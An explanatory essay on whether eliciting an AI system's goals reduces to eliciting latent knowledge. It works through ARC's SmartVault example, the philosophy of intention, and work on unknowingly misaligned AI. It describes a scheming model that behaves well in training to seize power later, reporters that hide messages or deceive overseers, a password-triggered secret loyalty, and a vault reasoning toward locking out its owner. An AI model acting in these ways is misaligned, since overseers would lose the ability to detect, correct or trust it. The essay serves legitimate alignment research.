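# Whether eliciting an AI system's goals reduces to eliciting its latent knowledge

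## Eliciting latent knowledge and the question about goals

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is an open problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. A model's latent knowledge is information it uses in its own computation but does not state in its output. Machine learning can produce a model that predicts events very well even though its developers cannot find out what it inferred to make those predictions. A solution to ELK would be a training method that gets the model to report its latent knowledge honestly, including on matters that people cannot check themselves.

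*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) sets out the problem for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that researches the theory of alignment. The paper's questions are about plain facts, such as whether a diamond is still in its vault. People who oversee AI systems often want to know what a system is trying to achieve. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) lists questions for an ideal overseer, including whether a model has an objective that it would not admit to if asked directly.

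If a model's goals are among the things it knows, then a method that makes models report what they know should also reveal their goals, and eliciting goals would reduce to ELK. How far this holds depends on what a solution to ELK, as ARC posed it, would provide, and on what "goal" and "reduce" mean, since people use both words loosely.

### The SmartVault

Christiano and colleagues explain the problem through the SmartVault, an imaginary building that holds a diamond. Its security system has a camera, many other sensors, and many actuators that can work together in complicated ways to stop even a skilled robber. The owner can watch the room through the camera but doesn't know how to operate the actuators, so an AI system operates them.

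The central part of that system is the *predictor*, a neural network that takes in the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. People rate a sample of these forecasts, and another model learns to predict the ratings. A search procedure then goes through many sequences of actions and carries out one whose forecast looks good. The owner only has to judge the resulting video and does not have to understand the actions.

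The search looks for actions after which the camera will show a diamond, but nothing checks that the real diamond is safe. Leaving it on its pedestal is only one way to get that image. A glass copy would also work, as would a screen in front of the lens showing a picture of the room. A strong enough search may find such a plan simply because its forecast scores well, even if no part of the system aims to deceive.

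Christiano and colleagues think it is sensible to install more cameras, but they do not want to depend on them, because a sufficiently capable system may get around any fixed set of sensors. They would also rather not live in a world where owners keep adding sensors to protect their diamonds from their own security systems.

Their alternative starts from the predictor's accuracy. Suppose that a robber puts up the screen and takes the diamond, and that the predictor correctly forecasts a picture of a diamond. A forecast based on a normally working camera would have shown an empty pedestal, so the predictor's computation must have taken the screen into account. The predictor therefore already contains the information that would change the owner's mind, and the owner needs a way to extract it. If the owner could get an honest answer to "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?", they could reject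 every plan for which the answer is no, without learning how the tampering worked.

### Training a reporter

The obvious remedy, which Christiano and colleagues call their baseline, is to train the network to answer questions. The developers add a *reporter* to the predictor. It shares the part of the network that works out what is happening, and it answers questions asked in ordinary language. To get training data, the developers let a weak AI run the vault, so that people can follow everything that happens. The weak AI sometimes tampers with the camera, but so clumsily that anyone can see it. People write down the right answers for these cases, and training adjusts the reporter until its answers match. The developers then attach the reporter to the strong system and hope that what it learned on easy cases carries over to plans that nobody can follow.

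There is some reason for this hope, because the predictor already has a model of the situation, and the most natural way to answer a question about the situation may be to put that model into words.

To see what else the reporter might learn, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) assumes for the sake of argument that the predictor and the human observer both reason with a Bayes net. A Bayes net is a network of variables joined by arrows that show which variables depend on which, and it can be used to calculate how probable unseen facts are given the seen ones. The two nets need not use the same variables. The human net might have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in the robber's bag", while the predictor's net might have a separate variable for every point in space, recording what is there. *ARC's first technical report*, a short announcement,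 describes the mapping from an AI's model of the world to a human's as the core difficulty.

One possible reporter, the *direct translator*, does this mapping. It searches the predictor's points in space, finds the diamond, and sets the human variable to match, so it answers with what the predictor itself represents as true. Another possible reporter, the *human simulator*, takes only the actions and the video from the predictor and answers with what a person would conclude from them.

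A little notation shows why the training data cannot tell them apart. Let *z* stand for the predictor's internal state, *v* for the video and actions that a person can see, and *q* for a question. The direct translator computes some function T(*z*, *q*), and the human simulator computes H(*v*, *q*). People wrote the labels (the answers that training treats as correct) after watching the video, so every label equals H(*v*, *q*) by construction. The developers chose cases in which people get the answer right, so on those cases T(*z*, *q*) equals H(*v*, *q*) as well. The loss, which measures how far a reporter's answers lie from the labels, is therefore the same for both. To the question whether the diamond is still on the pedestal, they answer like this:

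| What happens in the vault | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator | In the training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays where it is | A diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A robber carries it off in full view | An empty pedestal | No | No | Yes |
| A robber tapes a photograph over the lens and takes the diamond | A hand, then a photograph | No | No | Yes |
| A robber feeds the camera a flawless forgery and takes the diamond | A diamond | No | Yes | No |

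The reporters differ only in the last row, which matters to the owner and which people cannot label. Mistaken labels make the problem worse, because when a person misjudges a training case, the human simulator reproduces the mistake and gets a lower loss than the direct translator, which answers correctly.

None of this proves that training would produce the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues say only that it is not obvious which of the two would emerge, and that they would like an argument or a method that settles the question. They test training strategies through a game in which a builder proposes a strategy and a breaker tries to describe a coherent situation where it yields a reporter that gives false answers. One such situation, however unlikely, is enough for the strategy to fail. This standard is so severe that a strategy that fails it might still work on the systems people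 build.

Much of the 2021 report consists of rounds of this game. Some proposals improve the labels, for example by having the person who operated the vault explain what happened, since whoever planned a trick understands it better than an observer does. The breaker replies by describing a reporter that reasons as well as anyone could using human concepts. This reporter catches every trick a person could devise but misses an attack that exploits a fact about transistors that no human knows.

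Other proposals keep the labels unchanged and add a regulariser, a term in the training objective that favours one kind of solution over another when both fit the data. A penalty on complexity can favour the direct translator when the predictor is small, because the translator needs only a dictionary while the human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. But the dictionary gets longer as the predictor grows and the model of human reasoning does not, so for a large enough predictor the penalty favours the human simulator. A penalty on computing time is more promising, because the direct translator can reuse inferences that the predictor has already made. ARC could not rule out that this would work with a clever choice of training cases.

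A subtler idea is to penalise reporters that draw on the late stages of the predictor's computation. A theft happens before the camera records its aftermath, so an honest reporter could use earlier stages of the computation than the human simulator, which needs the predicted video. The breaker responds with a case in which a robber tampers with the camera first and decides afterwards whether to steal. The predictor then computes what people will believe before it computes whether a theft happens, so the penalty favours a dishonest reporter.

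### Narrow elicitation

ARC asked only for *narrow* elicitation, which means getting answers to questions that people already understand, in cases where the right answer would be unambiguous to someone who knew what was happening. "Is the diamond in the room?" is such a question when a robber has swapped the diamond for glass. "Is that really a strawberry?" does not qualify if an AI has assembled the object atom by atom, because people have never settled what would count as a strawberry. The reporter also does not have to teach its users new concepts, so a narrow solution may leave out something important that humans have no way to ask about.

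The same restriction excludes goals. Christiano and colleagues say that their questions concern facts outside the machine, "rather than claims about what the AI is 'trying' to do". They also exclude the question of whether the AI is lying. Facts about diamonds and cameras are easy to talk about, and an owner who could rely on the answers would not need to understand anything else about the AI's mental state. They also put off clarifying "agency" and defining "honesty", arguing that these questions are easier to tackle once a concrete case requires an answer. They hoped that narrow answers might be enough to steer a powerful system safely without investigating its goals.

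This was a decision about scope, not an argument that goals are impossible to elicit, and the formal statement of the problem does not exclude them. That statement begins with any trainable model and any loss, including the kind used to train agents that act in the world. A solution must provide a version of the model that performs about as well with about the same resources and that, when asked a question such as "What are you trying to do?", does not give an answer that it unambiguously "knows" to be worse than some other answer.

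To defeat a proposal, the breaker has to show a clearly false answer to a straightforward question, and under ARC's informal criteria for knowledge, that question should be about something "out there" in the world. A model that described every diamond correctly but its own aims wrongly would therefore not count as a counterexample. A method could meet ARC's standard in full and still give a developer no assurance that what it reports about goals is accurate.

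### What "goal" can mean

In the SmartVault as ARC describes it, the goal is clear from the design because engineers wrote the search procedure to look for forecasts with high ratings. The predictor only forecasts video. A reporter attached to it could draw on its knowledge of the diamond, the robber and the camera, but perhaps not on any goal of the system's own.

The harder case arises when training produces a network that itself chooses among plans. Christiano and colleagues discuss this case in an appendix on what they call learned optimisers. A predictor might come to contain an inner model of the world and use it to choose among plans, such as plans for using a scratchpad to make a good forecast. They say they have very little idea how hard ELK would be for such a system. It might be easy once the simpler case is solved, or it might be where most of the difficulty lies.

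A hypothetical later SmartVault uses a single network to read written instructions, process the camera feed and move the actuators. A question about this network's goal could refer to any of four things.

The question could concern the *instructed goal*, an aim stated in the text the model has received. If the owner types "Keep the diamond in the vault until Monday", that is the instructed goal whether or not the vault acts on it.

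The question about goals could concern the model's *current plan*, the aim guiding what it is doing now. A model running a vault might plan at two in the morning to shut an intruder in the east corridor, and an hour later to restart a frozen sensor. Such plans change often, and the same plan can serve very different ends. The model may restart a camera to watch the diamond or to have a clean picture to show.

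A *learned final goal* is an aim that training put into the weights (the numbers inside the network that training adjusts) and that the model pursues for its own sake. This is usually what people have in mind when they ask what an AI system "really" wants. The worry about the SmartVault applies to these goals too, because the network may have learned to protect either the diamond or the picture of the diamond. If every theft during training left an empty pedestal on the screen, both goals would have led to the same actions and earned the same rewards. They would lead to different actions once the diamond could be lost while its picture stayed on the screen.

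Finally, an observer attributes a *behavioural goal* to a system only because it describes the system's behaviour well, without claiming that anything inside the system represents that goal. For example, a guard who has watched the vault for a year might say that it wants the doors shut. This description predicts the vault's behaviour well and may fit every night on record, even if the doors stay shut only as a by-product of a hundred separate reflexes. In that case the network does not represent shut doors as an aim, so a direct translator would have nothing to translate.

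All four can differ in the same vault at the same time. The instruction may be to keep the diamond safe, while the plan is to adjust the lighting, the final goal is a good picture, and the guard thinks the system likes its doors shut. A correct answer about one of these can badly mislead someone asking about another.

### What "reduces" can mean

In computer science, problem A reduces to problem B when any method for solving B yields a method for solving A. Applied strictly to goals, this gives *full reduction*, the claim that any solution to ELK also answers every question about the model's goals. One method that solves ELK but leaves one such question open would refute it. If ELK means narrow elicitation, the claim fails, because a method can meet ARC's standard without being reliable on questions about "trying". A defender of full reduction has to read ELK more widely, as getting a model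 to report everything it represents as true, and then show that this always includes its goals. Behavioural goals look like an immediate difficulty, because by definition, attributing one to a system doesn't imply that the system represents it.

*Partial reduction* is the claim that a solution to ELK answers some questions about goals, or answers them under added assumptions. Some version of this claim is plainly correct. A working reporter could report the instructed goal, because what the owner typed into the control panel is a fact about the world, though the owner could also just read it. A reporter could at least report where the current plan leads, since "Will the diamond be in the building tomorrow?" is a narrow question. But the answer would not show that the vault is acting in order to bring about that result.

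Eliciting latent knowledge reveals a learned final goal only under a further assumption, for instance that the vault represents its own final goal and uses that representation when it predicts its actions. How useful a partial reduction is depends mostly on whether real systems satisfy assumptions like this one.

The last reading, *shared method*, is the claim that the technique that solves ELK would also solve the goal problem, though the elicited knowledge does not contain the goals. Christiano and colleagues come close to this claim when they discuss deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training but pursues some other aim once its developers put it to use. They expect the techniques that solve ELK to apply there directly, because both problems call for a regulariser that prefers an "honest" policy to a different policy with the same loss. The vault that protects the diamond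 and the vault that protects the picture earn the same loss throughout training, as do the direct translator and the human simulator, so a method that selects the right member of one pair might also work for the other.

The parallel is good but limited, and the authors give it only a short paragraph and no worked example. The penalties they examine in detail exploit particular features of the human simulator, such as the need to carry a model of human reasoning or to wait for the video. A network that protects the picture need not have those features. A regulariser of this kind would also influence which goal a new model acquires in training, but it would not reveal what goal an existing model has, which is what an overseer with a finished system wants to know.

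### Work on ELK since 2021

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited the public to propose solutions. *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals, 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. A proposal won a prize if it dealt with all the counterexamples ARC had listed so far, but none of the proposals that received money solved the problem. ARC then gave new counterexamples to the main families of proposals.

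The most popular idea was to reward a reporter for being useful to another AI, which might, for example, use its answers to guess the predictor's internal state. A direct translator reports what is really happening, so it should be more useful than a human simulator. But a reporter can also encode information in the wording of its answers. Even if its wording is fixed, it can still hide a message in its answers about things nobody can check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon.

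Another family of proposals involved training a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors, in the hope that an honest reporter would need only a small adjustment at each step. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) responded by imagining a predictor that begins to model the world in a completely new way. An honest reporter would then have to learn an entirely new translation at once, and it may be easier to add a human simulator for the new part. ARC was pleased with the quality of the entries but found that most of them explored approaches it had already considered.

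The Alignment Research Center (ARC) then changed its approach. In *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, from November 2022, it returned to the example of the diamond and the cameras and considered how to distinguish a forecast in which the diamond really stays from one in which it only appears to. On an ordinary night, the predictor forecasts a picture of a diamond because there will be a diamond in front of the lens. If it forecasts the same picture on another night through a different internal process, that difference could trigger an alarm. Such an alarm would need a precise account of what it means to explain a network's behaviour, so that a computer could recognise when the usual explanation no longer holds, but it would not need a reporter to put anything into words.

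That account has been hard to find. David Matolcsi, who worked on the theory at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) for a little more than a year, described the main difficulties and his growing scepticism in a series of posts, *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025). *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by the ARC researcher Michael Winer from June 2026, shows how far the emphasis has moved. ARC now works mainly on mechanistic estimation, which means calculating from a network's weights how it will behave on average, without running it on a sample of inputs and assuming that the rest are similar. ARC hopes to estimate how often a model would do something catastrophic, then train the model until the estimate is acceptably small. Winer lists anomaly detection as an optional part of the plan. He writes that nobody has turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and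 that it is "mostly on the back burner".

Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2021 report, returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. In Christiano (2026), *returning to arc*, he bets on two claims. He thinks it very likely that every regularity in a network's behaviour has a good explanation, but he gives less than even odds that finding such explanations is not much harder than training the network was. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete, and thinks that if the attempt is going to fail, there is a significant chance of finding out within six to twelve months. He still believes that explanations could help to train models on the causes of what people observe, which is the part of the plan closest to ELK, but says that ARC has not spent much time on it recently.

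Faster research by AI systems has not yet removed the obstacle either. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set AI agents to work on ten failures, including deception and sycophancy, and the agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced human researchers. Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose failures that public benchmarks can measure. They give ELK as an example of a different kind of task, where success is hard to supervise and flawed human judgement can let an error through.

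## The argument that a model knows what it is trying to do

Someone who is carrying out a plan can usually say what it is for, and many people expect the same of a capable AI system. Binder, Chua and colleagues, in *Looking Inward*, trained language models to predict their own answers, partly in the hope that people could one day "just ask a model about its beliefs and goals". To support full reduction, this expectation has to become an argument, which needs four premises:

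1. A system that plans represents what it is planning for.
2. A system that models its situation also models itself, including its aims.
3. Such a representation counts as knowledge in the sense that ELK needs.
4. A solution to ELK elicits all such knowledge.

If all four are true, a solution to ELK elicits the system's goals. Premise 1 provides only a representation of some target. Premise 2 is necessary because a SmartVault may represent many targets, including the robber's, and the owner wants to know which one is the vault's own. How well each premise holds depends on the kind of goal:

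| | 1. Planning represents it | 2. The self-model includes it | 3. It counts as knowledge | 4. ELK elicits it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed goal | Yes, as text | Very likely | Yes | Yes |
| Current plan | Yes, at least as a standard for comparing actions | Likely on long tasks | Often | Narrow ELK gives its results, wider ELK its purpose |
| Learned final goal | Not necessarily | Only if the system can predict itself in unfamiliar situations | Doubtful | Only under wider ELK, and only as the system believes it to be |
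| Behavioural goal | Not necessarily | Possibly, as a self-description | Only if the self-model includes it | At most the self-description, which may be wrong |

### Planning and self-prediction

Premise 1 is most convincing for the current plan. A system that chooses among sequences of actions needs a standard for comparing them. In the original SmartVault, that standard is the predicted human rating, but no part of the system records that the search is for high ratings. Similarly, a simple chess program scores positions and plays the move that leads to the best score, but contains no statement that it is trying to win. Someone who could read every number in its memory would still have to work out from the program's structure what the numbers were for.

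A single network that runs the whole vault probably represents more than a score. To trap an intruder in the east corridor, it may have to close six doors in the right order, and it has to keep track of the intended result to tell whether it is making progress.

It doesn't need a learned final goal to do this. It might trap intruders for one reason and restart sensors for another, with no further end that both reasons serve. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, in *Intention* (1957), criticises Aristotle's argument that all of a person's actions have one final end. She agrees that people who act intentionally must sometimes do one thing for the sake of another, and that each chain of reasons has to stop somewhere, but not that all the chains must stop in the same place.

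Premise 1 is uninformative about instructed goals, because a network represents the owner's text even if it then ignores it. For behavioural goals, the premise can be false. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published in April 2026, describes models that often seem to "try" to make their work look good when it is sloppy or incomplete. The quotation marks around "try" are in the original, and they are appropriate because training that rewards work that looks good could produce this pattern in a network that does not represent looking good as an aim.

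A good argument supports premise 2. The vault will still be moving its actuators tomorrow, so it must predict its own actions to forecast tomorrow's footage well. An aim is a compact way to predict many actions, which is why people use aims to predict each other's behavior. Including its own aims in its model of the world would therefore help the vault make better forecasts.

But a system can predict itself without representing an aim. Binder and colleagues suspect that their models do this by self-simulation, in which the model internally works out what it would answer and then computes some property of that answer, such as its second letter. A vault that predicted itself this way could report that it would lock the east corridor without representing why. This kind of self-prediction may also be limited, since the models they tested managed it only on simple tasks and did no better than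 a crude baseline when the answer was as long as a film review.

A self-model can also include a goal that plays no part in planning. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) recounts earlier experiments in which researchers trained models to write insecure code or make risky decisions. The models could later describe these tendencies, although no training example had stated them. A network might therefore represent its behavioural goal as a description that fits its conduct, much as the vault's guard does.

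Such a description may be false. Suppose the vault's training data included its own brochure, which says that it protects diamonds. Its self-model may then contain the same claim, even if the network would let the diamond be taken as long as the picture stayed on the screen. A direct translator would report this mistaken belief, and the owner would get an honest but wrong answer about the vault's goal.

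### Anscombe and Davidson on knowing one's intention

Anscombe thought that people must know what they are intentionally doing, a claim philosophers have debated for decades. If her view applied to machines, a system would not need a separate self-model to know its plan.

Anscombe defines intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies. Someone who answers "I did not know I was doing that" rejects the question, so an action of which the agent is unaware isn't intentional. She adds that people have this knowledge without observing themselves. A man sawing a plank can say what he is doing without looking. She extends the idea to someone who directs a building project without seeing it and knows what is going on because he gave the orders. The vault is in a similar position when it sends commands to actuators that none of its sensors cover. Anscombe also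 asks how this can be knowledge if nobody carries out the orders.

On this view, a vault that was intentionally trapping an intruder would know that it was doing so, and premise 2 would follow from premise 1 for the current plan. However, Anscombe also holds that an agent may know an action under one description but not another. A man may know that he is sawing a plank but not that the plank belongs to his neighbour. Similarly, the vault may represent its action as keeping certain pixels bright but not as deceiving the owner. If asked whether it was deceiving the owner, it would then honestly answer no.

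Her claim is also about what someone is doing, whereas a learned final goal is more like a standing motive. She distinguishes acting out of friendship from acting with an intention, and calls friendship an "interpretative" motive. People can be sure that they are writing a letter but unsure whether they are writing it out of friendship or vanity.

The larger difficulty is that Anscombe's claim is about the concept of intentional action, so it cannot show that a particular machine has self-knowledge. If the vault turned out not to know what it was doing, we would conclude that it was not acting intentionally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) explains that philosophers who follow her contrast acting for a reason with the merely purposive behaviour of other animals. Another entry in the encyclopedia uses Harry Frankfurt's example of a spider, whose activity has a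 goal but is not intentional action. A vault could likewise lack self-knowledge and still lose the diamond.

Donald Davidson denied that people always know what they are intentionally doing. In his best-known example, a man writes on a stack of paper interleaved with carbon sheets, pressing hard because he intends to make ten legible copies. He doesn't know whether the pressure is reaching the bottom sheet, and he isn't confident that he is succeeding. Yet if he is making ten copies, he is certainly doing so intentionally. Stathopoulos quotes a second example in *Knowing Achievements*, in which a man writes a will to provide for his children but doubts until his death that it will work.

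Some of Anscombe's defenders reply that the man intends only to try. Others say that belief comes in degrees and that an intention only has to make him more confident than he would otherwise be. A third reply relies on the grammar of "is making". A woman can be crossing the road even if a car is about to hit her, so the man can know that he is making ten copies without knowing that he will end up with ten.

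Stathopoulos argues that Davidson's examples depend on treating the actions as "achievements", meaning things a person can be doing now only if they will later have done them, such as winning a race. To know that they are doing such a thing, a person has to know the future. Stathopoulos thinks a defender of Anscombe can reasonably deny that anyone does an achievement intentionally, since the runner intentionally runs the race and winning it is a possible result. Alternatively, the defender can hold that if someone does an achievement intentionally, they know that they will succeed.

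This dispute doesn't affect premise 1. The copier represents ten legible copies as his aim, and even on Davidson's account he knows that he is trying to make them. The example does undermine one apparent way to rescue narrow elicitation, which is to find out what a system intends by asking what it expects to happen. If asked only whether the tenth sheet would be legible, the copier would say that he had no idea, and so would a man who always presses hard and doesn't care about the tenth sheet.

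The philosopher Paul Grice rejected Anscombe's account, and his reasons bear on premise 2. He objected that if people could believe, without prior evidence, that they will do what they intend, decisions would be a form of "licensed wishful thinking". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Grice held that people infer what they are going to do from the condition of their will and what they know of their abilities. On this account, the will is separate from the belief about it, so an agent could have the will without the belief. Finding out whether a given network has both requires experiments, not just an analysis of the word "intention".

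### Whether a goal meets ARC's criteria for knowledge

Even if a vault represents its goal as its own, the argument still needs Premise 3, that this counts as knowledge in the sense ELK requires. Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of knowledge against which to check this premise. They list features that together are strong evidence that a model knew a better answer than the one it gave, but they stress that these features are not necessary conditions and that, for now, people have to use their own judgement.

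Some of the features concern the question. It must be unambiguously about something "out there" in the real world, called Z, and the two answers must be very different. Z must have observable effects that people roughly understand, and the model must understand how people talk about Z. Other features concern the model's computation. Z must matter to the training loss, so that if Z had been different, different outputs would have been best. Some feature of the computation must be reliably correlated with Z, and the model must get a lower loss because of that correlation.

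The question of whether the diamond is still in the vault meets all of these conditions. A second question to test against them is whether the AI running the vault is trying to protect the diamond or the picture of the diamond.

This question may be about something "out there", since the network is a physical object and what happens inside it is as real as what happens to the diamond. One of ARC's own examples of narrow elicitation concerns what happens inside a person's head. Alice asks Bob for the capital of France and he says "Paris". Ordinarily, he says this because he knows the answer and is inclined to give it honestly, which corresponds to something in his brain, even if nobody knows the details. If a tiny machine has replaced that part of his brain and produces the word, it would be unambiguously wrong to say that he gave this answer because he learned it in school. By the same standard,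 "The vault did that to protect the diamond" could be unambiguously wrong. However, people understand the normal case for Bob well, and they have no equally settled idea of what it means for a network to have an aim.

The criteria about the loss are harder for a learned final goal to meet. Protecting the diamond and protecting its picture lead to the same actions in training, so a self-model that distinguished the two goals would predict those actions no better than one that did not. Training would therefore not favor a network that keeps track of which goal it has. The parts of the network that implement the goal do lower the loss, but they do so by controlling the actuators, and acting on a goal is different from having a belief about it.

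An instructed goal fits the criteria better because the loss depends on reading it correctly. A current plan can qualify if training includes long tasks in which the network does better by anticipating its own next steps. A network might also come to know its final goal without being directly rewarded for it, as a by-product of understanding agents well in general. ARC could still call that knowledge, since the criteria are not necessary conditions, but nothing in the training guarantees that the network will acquire it.

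Premise 4 is that a solution to ELK elicits all the knowledge the system has according to the other premises. This is false for narrow elicitation, which leaves out questions about "trying". The formal treatment in Friedl et al. (2026) also starts from beliefs about the world, in particular about variables in the environment that are hidden from the person asking. A wider version of ELK that covered everything a system believes would make premise 4 true by definition, but it would still reveal only what the system believes about its goal.

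Even this wider version would have to be applied to the right part of the system. In their discussion of learned optimisers, Christiano and colleagues say that a realistic AI probably contains many inner models, each able to form its own latent knowledge. If one of them does the planning, a reporter trained on the outer network might describe the vault perfectly without ever reporting the planner's aims. They sketch ways to extend ELK to inner models, such as having people identify the inner model and apply ELK to it directly, but none is a worked-out method.

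### The argument from concealment

In one kind of system, knowledge of its own goal could clearly lower the loss. Suppose a network wants to take the diamond and has worked out that its developers would retrain it if they knew. It behaves well in training so that they will put it in charge of a vault. To do this, it has to distinguish what it would do if it were free to act from what the developers want to see. It also has to remember what it is hiding, and from whom, until it is safe to act.

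A network like this meets the first three premises. It represents the theft as the purpose of its plan and as its own aim. This representation also lowers its loss, because the network needs it to determine when to hold back. A network can have a harmless habit without representing it, but it is hard to see how it could deceive deliberately without representing the deception. This is encouraging for someone who wants to reduce goals to latent knowledge, because the assumption that a model knows its goal seems most plausible for models that are deceiving their developers, which are also the most dangerous.

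The argument is sound, but only for goals that a system is hiding. The vault that protects the picture is not hiding its goal, and it can lose the diamond without ever having represented the difference between that goal and the one its developers intended.

Pan (2025), in *Will misaligned AIs know that they're misaligned?*, argues that even a scheming system, meaning one that behaves well in training as a strategy for gaining power later, may not know its goal. Pan points out that a system can have a reason to scheme if it merely suspects it has some long-term goal. Getting through training and into deployment will help it achieve such a goal, whatever the goal is, and it loses nothing by behaving well in training if it has no such goal.

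Let *p* be the probability the system assigns to having a long-term goal that power would help it achieve, *b* the benefit of scheming if it has such a goal, and *c* the loss from scheming if it does not. Scheming is worthwhile when *p* × *b* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *c*. If *c* is zero, any *p* above zero is enough, and the content of the goal does not enter the calculation. People sometimes reason this way too. Pan gives the example of someone who freezes their eggs because they are unsure whether they will want children.

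Pan adds that a schemer may have little reason to learn more about its goals, since power is useful for most goals. Penalties on long reasoning in training, and monitoring in deployment, could also discourage a system from thinking about its goals. It might remain unsure of them until well into an attempt to take over.

This weakens the argument from concealment but does not defeat it. Pan's schemer still represents its current plan, which is to behave well to gain power. A reporter that could describe that plan would give the developers ample reason to stop. They would learn that the system was scheming, but they might not learn what it wanted power for, because the system would not know either.

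### Unknowing misalignment

Pan's essay is mainly about the possibility that a system does not know its own goals. Pan calls an AI misaligned if it acts in a reasonably coherent, goal-directed way across situations and behaves egregiously in some of them. It is *unknowingly* misaligned if it is less confident than its human overseers that it will behave egregiously, and less confident about the goals that characterise this behaviour. For example, developers might find in tests that a helpful assistant tries to seize power when given the chance, even though the assistant does not predict that it would.

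The mechanism Pan describes does not require a hidden motive. An AI system cannot foresee every situation it will encounter after its release, and even when it can foresee one, it may be unable to predict how it would act without being in it. Some experiences may also change how it tends to act. A system whose developers removed stories about AI takeovers from its training data might never consider taking over until an obvious opportunity arose. Another might behave differently after learning how people have treated AI systems. A third might have a secret loyalty that it is unaware of until it reads the password that activates it.

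If developers asked any of these systems beforehand whether it would turn against them, it could honestly say no, and a lie detector would not react. A system could also make the opposite mistake and honestly report a treacherous goal that it did not have. Pan recalls a speaker who compared this case to a character in the television comedy *Parks and Recreation* who believes that he will one day betray the government but never does.

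Pan thinks it plausible but not certain that a system's first bad act would lead it to realise what kind of system it is. Many copies of a model run at once, and each may have no memory of what the others have done. A system that caught itself cheating on a test might also not see this as strong evidence that it would one day try to seize power.

How much this objection weakens the reduction depends on what "goal" means. Pan attributes goals and knowledge to an AI when doing so is a good way to predict its behaviour, so the goals are behavioural goals in the terms used here. A defender of the reduction could answer that the assistant had no goal of seizing power until the opportunity arose, and so had nothing to report. This answer is harder to give in the password case, because training has put the loyalty into the weights before the trigger appears. The loyalty may not be represented anywhere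 that the network's self-model can access.

Pan thinks that unknowing misalignment is unlikely and estimates its probability among misaligned near-future systems by multiplying three rough guesses.

The first guess is a 25% chance of low introspection, meaning that the system cannot learn its values through privileged access to its own internal states. Pan considers this unlikely because early experiments have found some introspection in models, though often only after developers trained them for it.

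The second, 30%, is for low reflection, where the system cannot work out its values from its past behaviour or by reasoning about what it would do in future situations. Pan expects this kind of reasoning to develop more slowly than skills such as coding, where answers are easy to check. Some developers may also unintentionally make it harder by using inoculation prompting, which tells a model during training that a certain kind of bad behaviour is allowed and does not mean that it is misaligned. A model that accepts this can no longer infer from such behaviour that it is misaligned.

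The third guess, 60%, is for what Pan calls differential goals research, where people can discover the system's goals through extensive experiments on its behaviour or internal workings, but the system cannot run such experiments on itself. Multiplying the three guesses gives 0.25 × 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.045, or 4.5%.

This figure probably understates the problem for ELK. If introspection and reflection tend to fail together, and 30% is the chance of low reflection on its own, the true figure is higher. Pan's definition also compares the system with its overseers, so it leaves out systems whose goals nobody knows. Without the requirement that people succeed where the system fails, the estimate would be between 4.5% and 7.5%, the product of the first two guesses.

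A reporter can draw only on what the network represents at the time. If a system could discover its goals through a week of reflection or a series of experiments but has not yet done so, its goals are not yet latent knowledge. Only introspection counts for such a system, so the relevant figure is closer to Pan's 25%.

These are one person's quick guesses from December 2025, and Pan says it is unclear how current evidence should change them. Pan finds that one model that had learned to cheat in training seemed to understand that it was motivated to cheat and that its developers disapproved. It was less clear whether the model expected to do anything worse, or knew whether its goals extended into the distant future.

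### Goals that a model settles later

A system may also change its view of its goals by thinking about them. Capable models routinely break a task into smaller ones, and when they finish one they have to recall what it was for. Suppose the vault has just restarted a sensor so that it can see the room. It needs to see the room to guard the diamond, and it guards the diamond because the owner asked it to. It could then consider why it does what the owner asks. Its list of tasks doesn't answer that question, because the instructed goal was at the top of the list.

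The vault might conclude that its real aim is to do what the owner would want, or that it follows whatever instructions appear in its input. It might also conclude that the diamond's safety is what matters, and that the diamond would be safer if the owner could not open the door. Its training did not cover such reasoning, so good behaviour in training is only weak evidence of where the reasoning would lead. If the vault has a lasting memory, it may store its conclusion and act on it from then on.

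The vault may reveal a goal that training had already put into the model's weights. In that case, an honest answer the day before would have been either "I don't know" or a sincere mistake, and a better theory of the network might have corrected it. Or the vault may lead the model to settle a question that had no answer before, as people sometimes do when they decide what they want from life. The honest answer the day before would then have been correct, and no elicitation method could have improved on it, but it would be out of date a day later.

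In either case, overseers would have to repeat the question whenever the system had done a lot of new thinking. They could instead let an isolated copy of the vault reflect at length and then examine its conclusions, although another copy might reason differently. Pan points out that if the system and its overseers both knew what the system wanted, they might reach a deal that was good for both. But helping a system understand its own misalignment could also make it pursue its goal more coherently, and so make it more dangerous.

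## The argument that a goal is not a belief

Many philosophers would object to the premise of the argument for full reduction, that a goal is one of the things a system may know. In their view, wanting something is a different kind of state from believing something, so a method that extracted every belief a system had could still miss what the system was trying to do.

### Direction of fit

Philosophers often distinguish beliefs from desires by asking what should change when a state of mind and the world don't match. PhilPapers' overview *Desire and Motivation* describes beliefs as having a "mind-to-world" direction of fit, because their function is to represent the world accurately, and desires as having a "world-to-mind" one, because their function is to bring the world into line with them.

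In a well-known example from Anscombe's *Intention*, a man walks round a town buying what is on his shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may end up identical. If both say "butter" but the man has bought margarine, the detective should correct his record, whereas the man has to go back to the shop because crossing out "butter" on his list wouldn't fix the mistake.

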